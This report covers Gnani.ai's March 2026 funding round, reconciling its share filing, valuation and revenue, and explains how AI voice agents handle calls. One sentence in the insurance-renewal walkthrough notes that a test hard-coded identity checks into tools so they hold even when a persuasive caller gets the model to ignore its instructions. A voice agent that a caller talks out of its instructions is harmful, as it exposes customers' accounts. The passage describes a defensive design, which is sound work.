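# Gnani.ai's $10 million Series B round of March 2026

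## The company, its investors and the March 2026 announcement

Gnani.ai, a company in Bengaluru, India, makes software for spoken conversations between businesses and their customers, mostly over the telephone and mostly in Indian languages. Its main clients are banks and insurers. On 31 March 2026 it announced a $10 million investment led by Aavishkaar Capital, an impact investor (a fund manager that seeks both a measured social or environmental benefit and a financial return). Info Edge Ventures, already a shareholder, also invested.

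Gnani.ai described the deal as a Series B investment and the first close of a larger round, in a statement that appeared in Outlook Business' *Gnani.Ai Raises $10 Mn in First Tranche of Funding Round*. A Series B is usually a young company's second large sale of new shares to professional investors, made when it already has customers and wants more. In a first close, the investors who have agreed terms pay in while the company looks for others. Padmanabhan (2026), in *Gnani.ai raises $10 million in funding from Aavishkaar Capital*, reported from an interview with chief executive Ganesh Gopalan that the round remained open and might take in more money.

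It is not entirely clear how much each investor paid. According to Padmanabhan, Aavishkaar invested the whole $10 million, about ₹94 crore, and Info Edge added an undisclosed sum. (A crore is ten million; ₹1 crore was then worth a little over $100,000.) The company describes the investment as "led by" Aavishkaar, which could also mean that Info Edge's money was part of the $10 million. Aavishkaar's release, available in StartupTalky's *Aavishkaar Capital Backs Gnani.ai in USD 10 Million Series B Round*, presents the full amount as Aavishkaar's and mentions Info Edge only as an existing backer. Entrepreneur India's *Gnani.ai Raises INR 68 Cr Funding Led by Aavishkaar Capital* gives a smaller figure, ₹68 crore; the next section discusses the difference.

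### What the money is for

The company said it would use the money to expand abroad, improve its agentic AI, develop more multilingual and industry-specific products, and hire in engineering and product design. It did not say how much it would spend on any of these. Gopalan said Gnani.ai had entered Japan and the Far East, was working with customers in West Asia and had some customers in the United States. The new money would pay for research and development and for closer work with customers abroad, he said. He also told Padmanabhan that the company was already "adequately funded", so this money is for faster growth rather than survival.

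The two versions of the plan differ in one word. Outlook Business reports that the company will advance its "agentic" AI capabilities, while Aavishkaar's release uses "generative". Generative AI produces new text, speech or images. Agentic AI also takes actions, such as looking up an account or sending a payment link, and chooses its next step based on the result. Both texts describe Gnani.ai as an agentic AI company, so the different wording probably doesn't reflect a different plan.

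Gnani.ai had raised money for expansion abroad before. When Info Edge invested in 2024, Gnani.ai said it would use the money to increase sales and expand "across geographies", according to Pathak (2024) in *Gnani.ai raises $4 Mn in Series A round from Info Edge Ventures*.

### The founders and the earlier rounds

Gopalan and Ananth Nagaraj, now the chief technology officer, started the company in July 2016, Nagaraj said in AI Time Journal's *Interview with Ananth Nagaraj, Founder of Gnani.ai*. Between them they had worked at Texas Instruments, IBM and Aricent, according to Indian Startup News. Nagaraj's background was in signal processing, the branch of engineering that deals with sound and other measurements that change over time. He said the original idea was to use speech recognition to make information accessible to large and diverse populations, which is similar to the aim Aavishkaar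 gave for investing ten years later. The company's website lists a third co-founder, Bharath Shankar, who runs product and engineering.

Samsung's venture capital arm was Gnani.ai's first large outside backer. In 2019 it invested a total of $8.5 million in four Indian startups. It included Gnani.ai because the company's speech recognition engine might one day let Bixby, the voice assistant on Samsung phones, work in Indian languages, according to Inc42's *Samsung’s Venture Unit Invests $8.5 Mn In Four Startups In India*. A later Inc42 report, *Info Edge Joins Gnani.ai’s Cap Table With Fresh Funding*, puts Gnani.ai's share at $1.68 million and its total funding before 2024 at $4 million. It also lists Lakshmi Narayan and BVR Mohan Reddy among the company's backers.

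Info Edge Ventures followed with ₹30 crore on 30 July 2024. Gnani.ai put this at about $4 million. Three days earlier, Inc42 had reported the sum as ₹25 crore, or $3 million; at that exchange rate, ₹30 crore is $3.6 million. Gnani.ai called the 2024 investment its Series A, but Electronics B2B had used the same label for the Samsung investment five years before, so the round labels don't reliably show how many times the company had raised money. Indian Startup News put the company's total funding after the July 2024 investment at around $8 million. At its announced size, the first close of March 2026 was therefore larger than all the earlier funding combined.

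The two investors in the new round had different reasons for backing the company. Info Edge Ventures is the venture capital arm of Info Edge, the Indian internet company that runs the job site Naukri.com. It made an ordinary venture capitalist's argument about founders and timing. In Fintech BizNews' *Gnani.ai Gets Capital From Info Edge Ventures*, its partner Chinmaya Sharma praised founders who set out to solve a problem instead of looking for a use for AI, and said Gnani.ai had been doing its work since before AI became fashionable.

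Aavishkaar Capital is part of the Aavishkaar Group, an impact investor in emerging markets. It has been adding "deep-tech" companies, whose products depend on hard engineering or science, to its portfolio, and its release described such investments as "development bets". Shilpa Maheshwari, a managing director there, said this technology should help with farming, financial inclusion, climate adaptation and access to services. She told Padmanabhan that Gnani.ai's many languages were the "turning point" in the decision. The release does not include a target or measurement that would show whether supplying call automation to banks serves those ends.

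### One telephone call

A borrower might ring her lender and ask, half in Hindi and half in English, "meri next EMI kab due hai?" (when is my next monthly instalment due?). At telephone quality, her voice reaches the software as 8,000 measurements of the sound wave per second. Gnani.ai maintains a developer page hosted by LiveKit (2026), which makes a toolkit for building voice agents. The page specifies chunks of 512 measurements, each holding 64 milliseconds of speech.

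Speech recognition turns this stream into text, which goes to a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment from all the text before it. The model starts with the lender's instructions and the borrower's question. It may reply straight away, or it may write a request to look up her loan. If it requests a lookup, ordinary software carries it out and adds the due date to the text, and the model then writes a sentence such as "Your next EMI is due on 5 August". Speech synthesis converts that sentence to audio.

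Engineers call this chain a cascade, and its parts are interchangeable. The sample code on the LiveKit page combines Gnani.ai's speech recognition and synthesis with Meta's language model, Llama 3.1. A voice-to-voice model replaces the chain with a single model that takes in audio and produces audio. Gnani.ai launched one in October 2024, according to a company release in The Week, *Voice AI Revolution Gnani.ai Launches Voice-to-Voice Language Model* (2024), and showed another, Inya VoiceOS, in February 2026.

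All these models consist of parameters, which are numbers set during training. For each training example, such as a recording with a known transcript, a program measures how far the model's output is from the right answer and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. A model with more parameters can hold more patterns but needs more computing for every word, which can mean a longer silence before it answers on a telephone call. Inya VoiceOS has 5 billion parameters. A newer language model, which Gnani.ai describes on the page *gnani-evon-v3.3-30B-A3B*, has 30 billion but uses only about 3.5 billion for any one fragment of text, because it sends each fragment through a few of its many sub-networks. All 30 billion must still be held in memory. At two bytes each they take up 60 gigabytes, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte NVIDIA H100, a chip the page lists as supported hardware.

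### Customers, calls and languages

In mid-2024 the company had over 100 customers, including about 40 lenders such as TVS Credit and Muthoot Finance. Gopalan told Inc42 that voice brought in around 90% of the business. Lenders use the software to sign up borrowers, provide customer support and collect debts. The founders said in 2024 that their platform had helped financial institutions collect over $2 billion in six months.

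Gopalan told Padmanabhan (2026), in *Gnani.ai in talks with investors for fresh funding*, that the company had more than 200 customers by February 2026 and had added over 100 since the previous April. This is hard to reconcile with the company's October 2024 release in The Week, which already gave a figure of over 150 enterprises, because adding 100 would bring the total to over 250. Some customers may have left, or the company may have changed what it counts. In the interview about the March round, Gopalan gave a lower range of 150 to 200.

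The figure of 30 million voice interactions a day also comes only from the company. Across 200 customers, that averages 150,000 a day each. Gnani.ai did not define an interaction in the announcement, and counting each question and answer separately would give a much higher total than counting whole calls. The company gives the number of languages as "more than 12" in the announcement, but as "40+ languages and dialects" on its page *We Build Voice AI that Works in the Real World*. The page for its current recognition model, *Gnani Prisma v2.5*, lists ten Indian languages plus Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. This last count is the useful one for a buyer because it applies to a particular product.

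### Products and dates

Gnani.ai raised the $10 million during a period of frequent releases, several of them tied to the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's programme to fund computing power, data and AI models made in India.

- In May 2025 the IndiaAI Mission selected Gnani.ai to build a model. It was one of four companies so chosen, according to Wilson (2025), in *Gnani.ai Launches Vachana STT, a Foundational Indic Speech-to-Text Model*, a post on the company's own site.
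- That post, of 19 December 2025, introduced Vachana STT, a speech recognition model trained on over one million hours of recordings. ("STT" stands for speech-to-text.)
- On 17 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the company showed Inya VoiceOS as a research preview and announced a version with 14 billion parameters to follow, as Padmanabhan (2026), in *Gnani.ai launches 5-billion-parameter voice AI model under IndiaAI Mission*, reported. The same day Gopalan confirmed talks with investors.
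- On 18 February it launched Vachana STT a second time, with the same training figures as in December, according to Padmanabhan (2026), in *Gnani.ai launches multilingual speech model Vachana STT as India pushes sovereign AI*.
- The investment followed on 31 March.
- Prisma v2.5, a recognition model, came out on 16 June, the date on the launch page *Gnani.ai Launches Prisma v2.5* (2026). The company claimed first place in eight of nine Indian languages, as Business Today's *Gnani AI launches Prisma v2.5* (2026) reported.
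- In August it released the language model Evon v3.3. Its page lists multi-step tool use, the core of agentic AI, as work still in progress, five months after the company had named agentic AI as a use of the new funds.
- In November it signed an agreement with the state government of Karnataka to train 1,000 students in voice and agentic AI and give them access to its models and computing resources, according to Hindustan Times' *Gnani AI signs MoU with Karnataka govt* (2026).

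Readers who follow the company through these months will meet the same products under different names.

| What it does | Earlier name | Later name | Ground for linking the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Vachana STT | Prisma | Nearly identical product pages; the code for Prisma still has "vachana" in it |
| Speech synthesis | Vachana TTS | Timbre | A notice to developers that vachana-voice-v3 is now timbre-v2.0 |
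| Voice-to-voice | Inya VoiceOS | Warp | Matching descriptions, each as India's first such model with 5 billion parameters |
| Automated conversations | Automate365 | Agents | Same function |
| Prompts for human call-centre staff | Assist365 | Assist | Same function |
| Identifying callers by voice | Armour365 | Biometrics | Same function |

Only the synthesis model has an explicit notice of renaming. The evidence for the recognition model is that the page for Prisma v2.5 repeats the text of an older page, *Gnani Vachana*, almost unchanged, including the claim of 10–20% fewer errors than leading alternatives and the figure of 14 million hours of training speech. Shankar told Business Today that Prisma v2.5 handles twice as much audio as the previous version at the same accuracy, the only measured change the company reports. The link between Inya VoiceOS and Warp is inferred from *gnani.ai*,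 a company profile in the directory of Numeum, a French trade association. The name "Inya" is also ambiguous. Inya.ai is a separate platform on which customers build their own agents, described in ChannelDrive's *Gnani.ai Unveils Inya.ai*, and some announcements use "VoiceOS" to mean the company's whole set of speech models instead of one.

Sources disagree on whether the company had already built the promised 14-billion-parameter voice model. Padmanabhan's report of 31 March lists it as built, but Outlook Business, in a second article that day, described it as still to come. The Numeum profile, which dates from after the Prisma launch, still gives the voice-to-voice model 5 billion parameters, and the 14-billion-parameter model it lists is an earlier version of Evon.

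Gnani.ai says it developed its technology entirely in-house and does not depend on other companies' models. However, NVIDIA has said the 14-billion-parameter voice model is built on NVIDIA's Nemotron Speech models, and Evon v3.3 also uses a Nemotron design and NVIDIA's training software. "In-house" therefore seems to mean that Gnani.ai trains and runs its models itself, though at least some of them build on another company's work.

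## The share sale, the valuation and the company's accounts

The ₹68 crore figure is the best-documented number in the deal because it comes from the company's regulatory filings. Entrepreneur India reported it on 30 March 2026, a day before the announcement. Gnani.ai's board had approved the issue of 1,647 new shares at ₹412,291.79 (about $4,400) each. The total is ₹67.9 crore, which Entrepreneur India rounded up and converted to $7.17 million.

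The price per share is high because Gnani.ai has only about 20,000 shares. If it had 20 million, the same stake would have cost the same amount, at about ₹412 a share.

### What the investors bought

The new shares are compulsorily convertible preference shares. Holders of preference shares are paid before ordinary shareholders when a company pays dividends or is wound up. "Compulsorily convertible" means that the shares must eventually become ordinary shares, on a date or at an event set in the contract, such as a stock market listing. Unlike lenders, the investors therefore cannot rely on repayment on a fixed date. Each funding round usually creates its own class of preference shares, such as "Series A" or "Series B", with its own price and rights.

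The ranking matters most if someone later buys the whole company at a low price. Investors commonly negotiate the right to recover what they paid before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If the investors in this round have that right and a buyer pays ₹200 crore for Gnani.ai, they could take back their ₹67.9 crore, about a third of the price. As ordinary shareholders with a stake of about 8.3%, they would receive only ₹16.6 crore. Ignoring other investors' rights, they would do better as ordinary shareholders only if the price were above ₹818 crore.

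Reports of the deal don't include the conversion ratio or the investors' rights if the company is sold, so the example shows how such shares usually work. It also shows why a startup's valuation tends to overstate the value of its founders' shares. The valuation multiplies the price of a protected share by the total number of shares, though many of them lack that protection.

### From ₹204 crore to ₹818 crore

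A pre-money valuation is the value that the investors and the company agree on before the new money arrives. The post-money valuation is that value plus the new money. The investors' stake is their payment divided by the post-money valuation.

The reported valuation for this round is ₹818 crore, up from ₹204 crore. Neither Gnani.ai nor Aavishkaar gave a valuation when announcing the deal, but the reported figure can be checked against the share price in the filing. If ₹818 crore is post-money, subtracting the ₹67.9 crore leaves a pre-money valuation of almost exactly ₹750 crore, a round number of the kind people agree on in negotiations. Dividing ₹750 crore by 18,191 shares gives ₹4,12,291.79, which matches the filing's price to the paisa (a hundredth of a rupee). The probability of so close a match by chance is only about 1 in 2,000.

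Gnani.ai therefore probably had 18,191 shares before the sale, including any reserved for employees and any convertible shares held by other investors. The 1,647 new shares brought the total to 19,838, which is worth ₹817.9 crore at the price in the filing. The new shares make up 8.3% of that total. If ₹818 crore had been the pre-money valuation, the same payment would have bought 7.7% of the company.

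The earlier valuation of ₹204 crore most likely dates from July 2024, when Info Edge made the last known investment before this one. Info Edge's *Letter to shareholders* (2025) dates its first investment in Gnani.ai to 29 July 2024, the day before the company announced it. If ₹204 crore was the post-money valuation then, the announced ₹30 crore bought 14.7% of the company.

According to the same letter, Info Edge's second venture fund had invested ₹40.38 crore in Gnani.ai by 31 December 2024, ₹10.38 crore more than the announced amount. The fund may have made a second payment in the autumn, or it may have bought shares from an earlier investor, in which case the extra money went to the seller, not to Gnani.ai. Info Edge did not explain the difference.

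Gnani.ai's value rose 3.7-fold in 20 months, from ₹204 crore after the 2024 round to ₹750 crore before the 2026 one. This is a fairer comparison than using the ₹818 crore value after the 2026 round, which is four times the 2024 figure but includes ₹68 crore of the new investors' cash.

### Why the filing and the announcement differ

Gnani.ai announced $10 million, or about ₹94 crore, but the shares in the filing account for only ₹67.9 crore. The exchange rate can't explain the remaining ₹26.1 crore, or about $2.8 million, because the two amounts would match only at a rate of 68 rupees to the dollar. The announcement's conversion implies a rate of 94, and Entrepreneur India's implies about 95.

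One explanation is that the $10 million is the total from both investors and the filing covers only part of it. The ₹67.9 crore might be Aavishkaar's payment, with Info Edge's ₹26.1 crore in a separate filing. The law firms' accounts fit this explanation. Bar & Bench's *Fox & Mandal, VERTICES PARTNERS, Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas act on Gnani.AI* describes $10 million raised in a round led by both Aavishkaar and Info Edge. SCC Online's *Fox & Mandal advised Gnani Innovations Private Limited (Gnani.AI) and its promoters*, a notice about the company's own lawyers, calls the whole round a "USD 10 million Series B funding round" and lists Info Edge as a participant. (Gnani Innovations is the company's legal name.) These lawyers helped negotiate and draft the documents, so they knew how much each investor was paying, but law firms often copy the public figure into such notices.

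The other main explanation is that Aavishkaar alone committed the full $10 million and paid it in instalments, in addition to Info Edge's money. The clearest source for this is Padmanabhan's report of the interview with Gopalan. Entrepreneur India's *Aavishkaar Capital Invests USD 10 Mn in Gnani.ai* (2026), published two days after the outlet reported the ₹68 crore, also attributes the full sum to Aavishkaar.

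In the first sentence of its release, Aavishkaar claims to have invested the full amount, but the headline StartupTalky published with it refers to a "USD 10 Million Series B Round", which would include money from all the investors.

Two other possibilities are less likely. An investor may have spent part of the $10 million on existing shares, which would not appear in a filing about newly issued shares. Or the ₹67.9 crore may already include money from both investors, with the rest promised but not yet paid. No report of the deal mentions either arrangement.

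On balance, the records point to a combined total. If Aavishkaar alone had paid ₹94 crore at the filed price, it would have received about 2,280 shares, but the filing shows only 1,647 for everyone it covers. The instalment theory therefore requires a later payment, which no source describes. A combined total also requires a second issue of shares, but the company did say that a second investor took part, and the first report of the filing came out before the announcement. The names of the people or funds that received the 1,647 shares would settle the question, but Entrepreneur India did not include them.

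The answer affects the size of the stake. If the remaining ₹26.1 crore bought new shares at the same price, the company issued about 633 more. The post-money valuation would then be ₹844 crore, and the full $10 million would have bought 11.1% of the company. The answer also affects whether this round was larger than all the earlier ones combined, since $10 million exceeds their total but the $7.17 million in the filing falls slightly short of it.

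### The rest of the round

Gnani.ai called the $10 million a first close but didn't say how much it wanted to raise in total. When Sarvam AI, another Indian AI company, announced its own first close in June 2026, it said it had raised $234 million of a planned $300 million, according to VCCircle's *Sarvam AI joins unicorn club with $234 mn cheque from HCL Tech* (2026). Without a target, outsiders can't tell how much of Gnani.ai's round was complete in March.

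The company does not appear to have announced a later close by early December 2026. Info Edge's *Letter to Shareholders* (2026), dated 22 June, lists Aavishkaar among the outside investors in its AI and engineering startups, which confirms that Aavishkaar joined but not how much it paid. A long gap after a first close can mean that new investors were hard to find or that the company didn't need them, and the latter would fit Gopalan's statement in March that it was adequately funded. Companies sometimes add investors without an announcement, so a later share issue might show up first in the filings.

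### Revenue and profit

The company's financial results improved sharply in the year before the deal. Padmanabhan and Entrepreneur India report the same revenue and net profit, and the other rows in the table are calculated from those figures.

| | FY24 (to March 2024) | FY25 (to March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | ₹23.09 crore | ₹53.87 crore |
| Net profit or loss | ₹0.51 crore loss | ₹3.19 crore profit |
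| Profit or loss as a share of revenue | −2.2% | 5.9% |
| Revenue minus profit (approximate total costs) | ₹23.60 crore | ₹50.68 crore |

Revenue grew by 133% while costs grew by about 115%. Of each additional rupee that customers paid, about 12 paise became profit and the other 88 went on costs. This is an improvement, but software companies often hope for more, because serving one more customer with a finished program should cost little. Voice agents cost more to provide, since each minute of conversation uses computing power and telephone lines.

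Gopalan told Padmanabhan that building nearly everything in-house gives the company "strong gross margins", but he gave no figure. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, such as computing, but before salaries for research or sales. He also said the company was "EBITDA profitable" in FY25, meaning it made a profit before interest, tax and the gradual write-down of equipment and other assets. This claim adds little to the net profit figure, which normally already accounts for those costs.

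A profit of ₹3.19 crore is small enough for minor items to matter. If Gnani.ai had kept Info Edge's ₹30 crore in a bank deposit at 7% from August 2024 until the end of the financial year, it would have earned about ₹1.4 crore in interest, nearly half of the profit. Whether this happened is unclear, because the press reports don't separate interest from customer revenue.

The FY25 accounts also predate most of the company's work on large models. The IndiaAI Mission selected Gnani.ai two months after that financial year ended, and the new speech models came later. The costs of that work, and any savings from the government computing credits that Info Edge values at ₹177 crore, fall in later years. The FY25 profit therefore came from the older business of automating calls for banks and other companies. It is good evidence that this business could cover its own costs, but not that it can also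 fund the development of large models.

FY26 ended on 31 March 2026, the day of the announcement. The company's results for that year do not seem to have reached the press by early December. *Gnani.ai Turns Profitable*, Shah's June 2026 article on a stock market site, used the FY25 figures. Shah took the profit as a sign that the company had found "sustainable, recurring revenue". One profitable year can't establish that, especially when it follows a loss-making one.

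The new investment of ₹67.9 crore shown in the filing equals 21 years of profit, or about 16 months of costs, at FY25 rates. Gnani.ai could therefore spend much more on research and foreign sales than its profits would allow, and may well report losses as a result.

### The price compared with revenue

Investors often compare young companies by dividing valuation by yearly revenue, because the companies' profits are small or negative. This round's investors valued Gnani.ai at ₹818 crore, or 15.2 times its FY25 revenue. The earlier valuation of ₹204 crore, if it dates from July 2024, was 8.8 times FY24 revenue.

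Growth in sales accounts for much of the higher valuation. Between the two rounds, the company's value before new money rose 3.7-fold, while its latest full-year revenue rose 2.3-fold. Investors also paid about 1.6 times as much for each rupee of sales, which accounts for the rest of the increase.

The multiple of 15 probably makes the price look higher than it was, because it is based on revenue that was already a year old. Aavishkaar would almost certainly have seen more recent numbers before investing. If revenue grew by 50% in FY26, to about ₹81 crore, the multiple was around 10. If it grew by 133% again, to about ₹126 crore, the multiple was 6.5. If it didn't grow, the multiple was still 15. The FY26 accounts will be a better guide to whether the price was reasonable than anything in the announcement.

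A new investor's valuation is somewhat more credible than one set by existing shareholders, who have a reason to set a high price because it makes their earlier investment look better. Aavishkaar had no earlier stake in the company. But it helped set the value of the whole company by buying about a tenth of it, and nobody has tested whether the rest would sell at the same price.

Info Edge typically raises the recorded value of a holding only after an outside investor has paid a higher price, or when an independent valuer finds that the company's performance justifies it. A new round such as this one can therefore produce a large gain on paper. If Gnani.ai issued no other shares between the two rounds, the ₹30 crore investment of 2024 was worth about ₹110 crore at the new price. In its 2026 letter, Info Edge wrote that it takes such interim returns with "a generous pinch of salt", and that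 several of its startups could still fail after their recorded value had risen. It said that only a sale or a stock market listing would show the real return.

### Thirty million interactions a day

When explaining the investment, Aavishkaar cited Gnani.ai's claim that it handles over 30 million voice interactions a day. The figure looks like a measure of the company's size, and it can be tested against the accounts.

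Thirty million interactions a day is about 11 billion a year. At that volume, FY25 revenue of ₹53.87 crore comes to 4.9 paise per interaction, or about a twentieth of a US cent. The comparison is slightly unfair because the interaction count dates from March 2026 and the revenue is for the year that ended in March 2025. If revenue grew by another 133% in FY26, it would come to 11.5 paise per interaction.

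An earlier count, reported in December 2025, was about 10 million calls a day. The table shows the revenue per unit for both counts, and how much conversation that revenue would pay for at ₹1 a minute. This assumed price, about one US cent, is deliberately low to favour the company's claim.

| Daily count | Yearly revenue | Revenue per unit | Talk time at ₹1 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million interactions | ₹53.87 crore (FY25) | 4.9 paise | 3 seconds |
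| 30 million interactions | ₹126 crore (if growth continued) | 11.5 paise | 7 seconds |
| 10 million calls | ₹53.87 crore (FY25) | 14.8 paise | 9 seconds |
| 10 million calls | ₹126 crore (if growth continued) | 34 paise | 21 seconds |

None of these times is long enough for a borrower to ask about a loan, wait for the software to look it up and hear the answer. At ₹5 a minute, they would be a fifth as long.

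At ₹1 a minute, the FY25 revenue would pay for about 1.5 million minutes of conversation a day, or some 740,000 two-minute calls. Thirty million such calls a day would be about 40 times as many. If customers made them all within ten hours, the company would have to handle an average of 100,000 conversations at once.

So the 30 million interactions are very unlikely to be full conversations that customers pay for by the minute. The count could be accurate if the company counts each question and answer separately. At three exchanges per call, December's 10 million calls would equal March's 30 million interactions without any growth. Real conversations usually have more than three exchanges, but many automated calls end quickly.

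Unanswered calls could also make up a large part of the total. A lender chasing a late payment may dial the same number several times before anyone picks up, and a system can log each attempt. A ten-second recorded reminder would also fit the revenue in the table's lower rows much better than a conversation would.

The company's other products could also add to the count. Entrepreneur India reports that they include a tool for analysing conversations. If Gnani.ai's software checks a recording of a call between two people, the company might count it as a voice interaction, although no voice agent took part. Customers would presumably pay less for this than for an agent that handles the call. Some may also pay a fixed yearly fee, in which case heavy use would lower the revenue per interaction.

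Another explanation is that use may have tripled between December and March. The customer figures don't suggest such a jump, though a few very large customers could have caused one. Until Gnani.ai defines an interaction, the number can't show how many people its agents serve or be meaningfully compared with another company's count of calls or minutes.

### Revenue per customer

The accounts fit the company's customer count better than its interaction count. In October 2024, about halfway through FY25, the company said it had over 150 enterprise customers. Dividing that year's revenue by 150 gives an average of ₹36 lakh per customer, or roughly $40,000, which is a plausible yearly bill for a bank or insurer that uses the software for part of its customer service.

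A handful of big lenders may provide most of the revenue while dozens of smaller customers run trials, and an average would hide that difference. Shah listed the loss of key clients among the risks to the company, but the published figures don't show what share of its revenue the largest clients provide.

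## How an AI voice agent handles a phone call

Gnani.ai's customers pay for calls that produce a result, such as a renewed policy or an agreed payment date. The company calls its software "agentic", a word that vendors use loosely. Whether it fits depends on what the software can do during a call.

### What "agentic" means

Voice software is agentic if it can take actions outside the conversation, such as looking up or changing a record, and chooses those actions based on the caller's words and the results of earlier actions.

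A phone system can act without a human and still not be an AI voice agent. A keypad menu can block a lost card when the caller presses 2, but a programmer laid out every path through it in advance. A scripted bot accepts speech instead of key presses. It matches the caller's words to a fixed list of requests and follows the script for that request, so it handles calls poorly when the caller changes her mind or wants two things at once. With software that assists human staff, such as Gnani.ai's Assist, an employee decides and acts, and the software only supplies prompts.

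A bot that can read out an account balance but can't change anything is harder to classify. If it runs the same lookup whenever it detects the word "balance", it is a scripted bot with a database connection. But suppose a caller asks whether her salary has come in, and a language model decides to request a list of recent deposits, then asks which of her two accounts she means. That bot is agentic under the definition above because it chooses its own steps, even though it can only read data. Some people use a stricter definition. Vardhan, in *Karta AI Raises $3 Million*, an October 2026 article about another Bengaluru voice AI company, distinguishes reciting information from completing the work behind a request.

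An agent that can only read an insurer's records can't renew a policy, so the caller still needs a human, but it also can't charge the wrong card. A buyer would want to know which records an "agentic" product can change and which changes need a person's approval.

### An insurance renewal, step by step

Suppose a woman whose car insurance runs out on Friday calls her insurer and says, "Meri car insurance renew karni hai, aur address bhi change ho gaya hai" (I need to renew my car insurance, and my address has changed too). A cascade, or chain of separate models, would handle the call roughly as follows.

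The agent first has to detect that the caller has finished speaking. A common method is to wait for a set period of silence. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), a test of eleven voice agents on bank-card calls, aimed for a wait of about 800 milliseconds in the systems that allowed it to be set. A shorter wait gives a faster reply but cuts more people off. Policy numbers are a particular problem because people pause between groups of digits, and the software may treat part of a number as the whole.

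Speech recognition has been running since she began speaking, so the transcript is nearly complete when the timer runs out. The recogniser has to handle both languages in one sentence. Some words matter far more than others on a call like this. One wrong character in a confirmation code hardly changes the word error rate, but the agent won't find the booking with it. For this reason, *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026), a comparison of twelve voice agents, checked names, dates and codes separately.

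The language model receives the transcript, the insurer's instructions and a list of tools. Each tool is a small program with a name, a description and blanks to fill in. "Find policy", for example, has blanks for a number and a name. To use a tool, the model fills in the blanks, and ordinary software runs the request. Here the caller hasn't given a policy number, so the model's first output should be a question.

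In *We Build Voice AI that Works in the Real World*, Gnani.ai reports a score of 37.99% on the Berkeley function-calling test and claims first place. The test measures how well language models write function-call requests. The company does not say which models it compared or which part of the test the score covers.

Before revealing anything, the insurer has to check who is calling. In a later test on electricity bills, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (*VAmoS Part Deux*, 2026) built this check into the tools instead of relying on the model to perform it. No account tool worked until the account number, full name and one further detail, such as a postal code, all matched. Three failures blocked further attempts. Such a rule still holds when a persuasive caller gets the model to ignore its instructions.

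After she passes the check, the order of the steps matters. If the premium depends on where she keeps the car, the agent must change the address before it quotes a price. It should then get her consent, renew the policy, and read the database's response before confirming the renewal, because otherwise it may tell her the policy was renewed when it wasn't.

Finally, speech synthesis turns the reply into sound, often starting on the first words while the model is still writing the rest. Bogavelli and colleagues found that mistakes at this stage were mostly in codes and numbers. These are hard to catch because a caller can't tell from the context that a confirmation code is wrong.

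### Where the time goes

The table breaks down the delay before a typical reply from Pipecat, an open-source toolkit for building cascades, in the bank-card test. The total is the measured median time from the end of the caller's speech to the start of the reply.

| Stage | Milliseconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to be sure the caller has finished | 800 | Target setting in the test |
| Finishing the transcript, writing the reply, network travel | 950 | What remains of the total |
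| First sound from speech synthesis | 200 | Upper figure given by Inworld, a synthesis vendor |
| Total | 1,950 | Measured by Meyer and colleagues |

The split is approximate because the test used a different company's synthesis model. But it suggests that about 40% of the silence is deliberate waiting, which a faster language model would not shorten.

Inworld puts the total delay of its cascade at 500–800 milliseconds. That figure probably excludes the time spent detecting the end of the turn, since an 800-millisecond wait would use up all of it. The fastest cascade in the bank-card test, from ElevenLabs, took 1,190 milliseconds.

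A lookup makes the silence longer. The language model has to run twice, once to write the request and once to turn the result into a reply, and the database takes time in between. In the tests by Bogavelli and colleagues, the three most accurate cascades averaged more than five seconds on such turns. Two faster cascades stayed under 2.7 seconds but completed fewer tasks correctly. An insurer can't simply pick the most capable language model, because a caller who hears five seconds of silence may think the line has gone dead.

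### How one wrong digit spreads

If a recogniser gets each digit right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get a whole ten-digit policy number right only 82% of the time (0.98 to the power of ten). On the other 18% of calls, the lookup returns nothing or somebody else's policy. The identity check then fails, and the agent can't renew the policy or change the address, even if the language model made no mistakes.

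Bogavelli and colleagues tested seven cascades and found that those that transcribed names, dates and codes more accurately tended to complete more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 would be perfect). Cascades that correctly transcribed fewer than 70% of these items completed 37% of their tasks, while the others completed 60%. The sample is small, and a company that picks a good recogniser may also pick a good language model, so the recogniser probably doesn't account for the entire gap.

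Systems that process audio directly, without a transcript, have the same problem. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them, and identity checks were still the main bottleneck in the failures it examined. The agents got names and email addresses wrong even after callers had spelled them out letter by letter.

### Voice-to-voice models

A voice-to-voice model processes sound much as a language model processes text. The 8,000 measurements in a second of telephone audio are too many to predict one by one, so an encoder cuts the sound into short frames and replaces each frame with the closest matches from learned catalogues of sounds. Each match has a number, and these numbers are the model's tokens. At 12.5 frames a second and eight tokens per frame, for example, a second of speech becomes 100 tokens, while the two or three words spoken in that second might be only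 a few text tokens. The model predicts the tokens of its reply, and a decoder turns them into sound.

The extra tokens can hold information that a transcript loses. A caller who hears the new premium and answers "haan, theek hai" (yes, fine) may be agreeing or about to hang up, and the transcript would be the same either way. Working directly on sound also saves the time spent passing text between models. Some designs can process the caller's speech while producing their own, which helps with interruptions. OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, works this way, according to *ChatGPT Launches Real-Time Voice AI That Listens And Speaks* (Ghosh, 2026).

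The main drawback of a single model for the insurer is less control. A cascade leaves a written record at each stage, so if the wrong policy comes up, an engineer can check whether the recogniser got a digit wrong or the language model miscopied it. The insurer can also screen a reply before the caller hears it, for example to block a promise of cover that the policy doesn't include. If the recogniser keeps getting a product name wrong, the insurer can replace the recogniser alone. With a single model, the same repair may require more training, which can change behaviour elsewhere. An engineer can still read the model's database requests, but not the steps that led to them.

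The two designs overlap in practice. GPT-Live handles the conversation in audio, but Ghosh reported that it passes harder requests to OpenAI's text models.

### Gopalan's case for removing the text stages

When Gnani.ai launched Inya VoiceOS in February 2026, Gopalan said voice-to-voice AI would not only be faster but also bring emotion into every interaction, with "significantly better accuracy than traditional cascaded systems", as quoted in FinTech BizNews' *Inya VoiceOS, 5Bn Voice-to-Voice Model Unveiled* (2026). The company also claimed a delay of under a second. Recent comparisons of the two designs support these claims to different degrees.

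The evidence is strongest on speed. Bogavelli and colleagues scored each system from 0 to 1 on whether it replied promptly without interrupting the caller. The three voice-to-voice systems scored 0.82–0.83, while the seven cascades scored 0.28–0.58.

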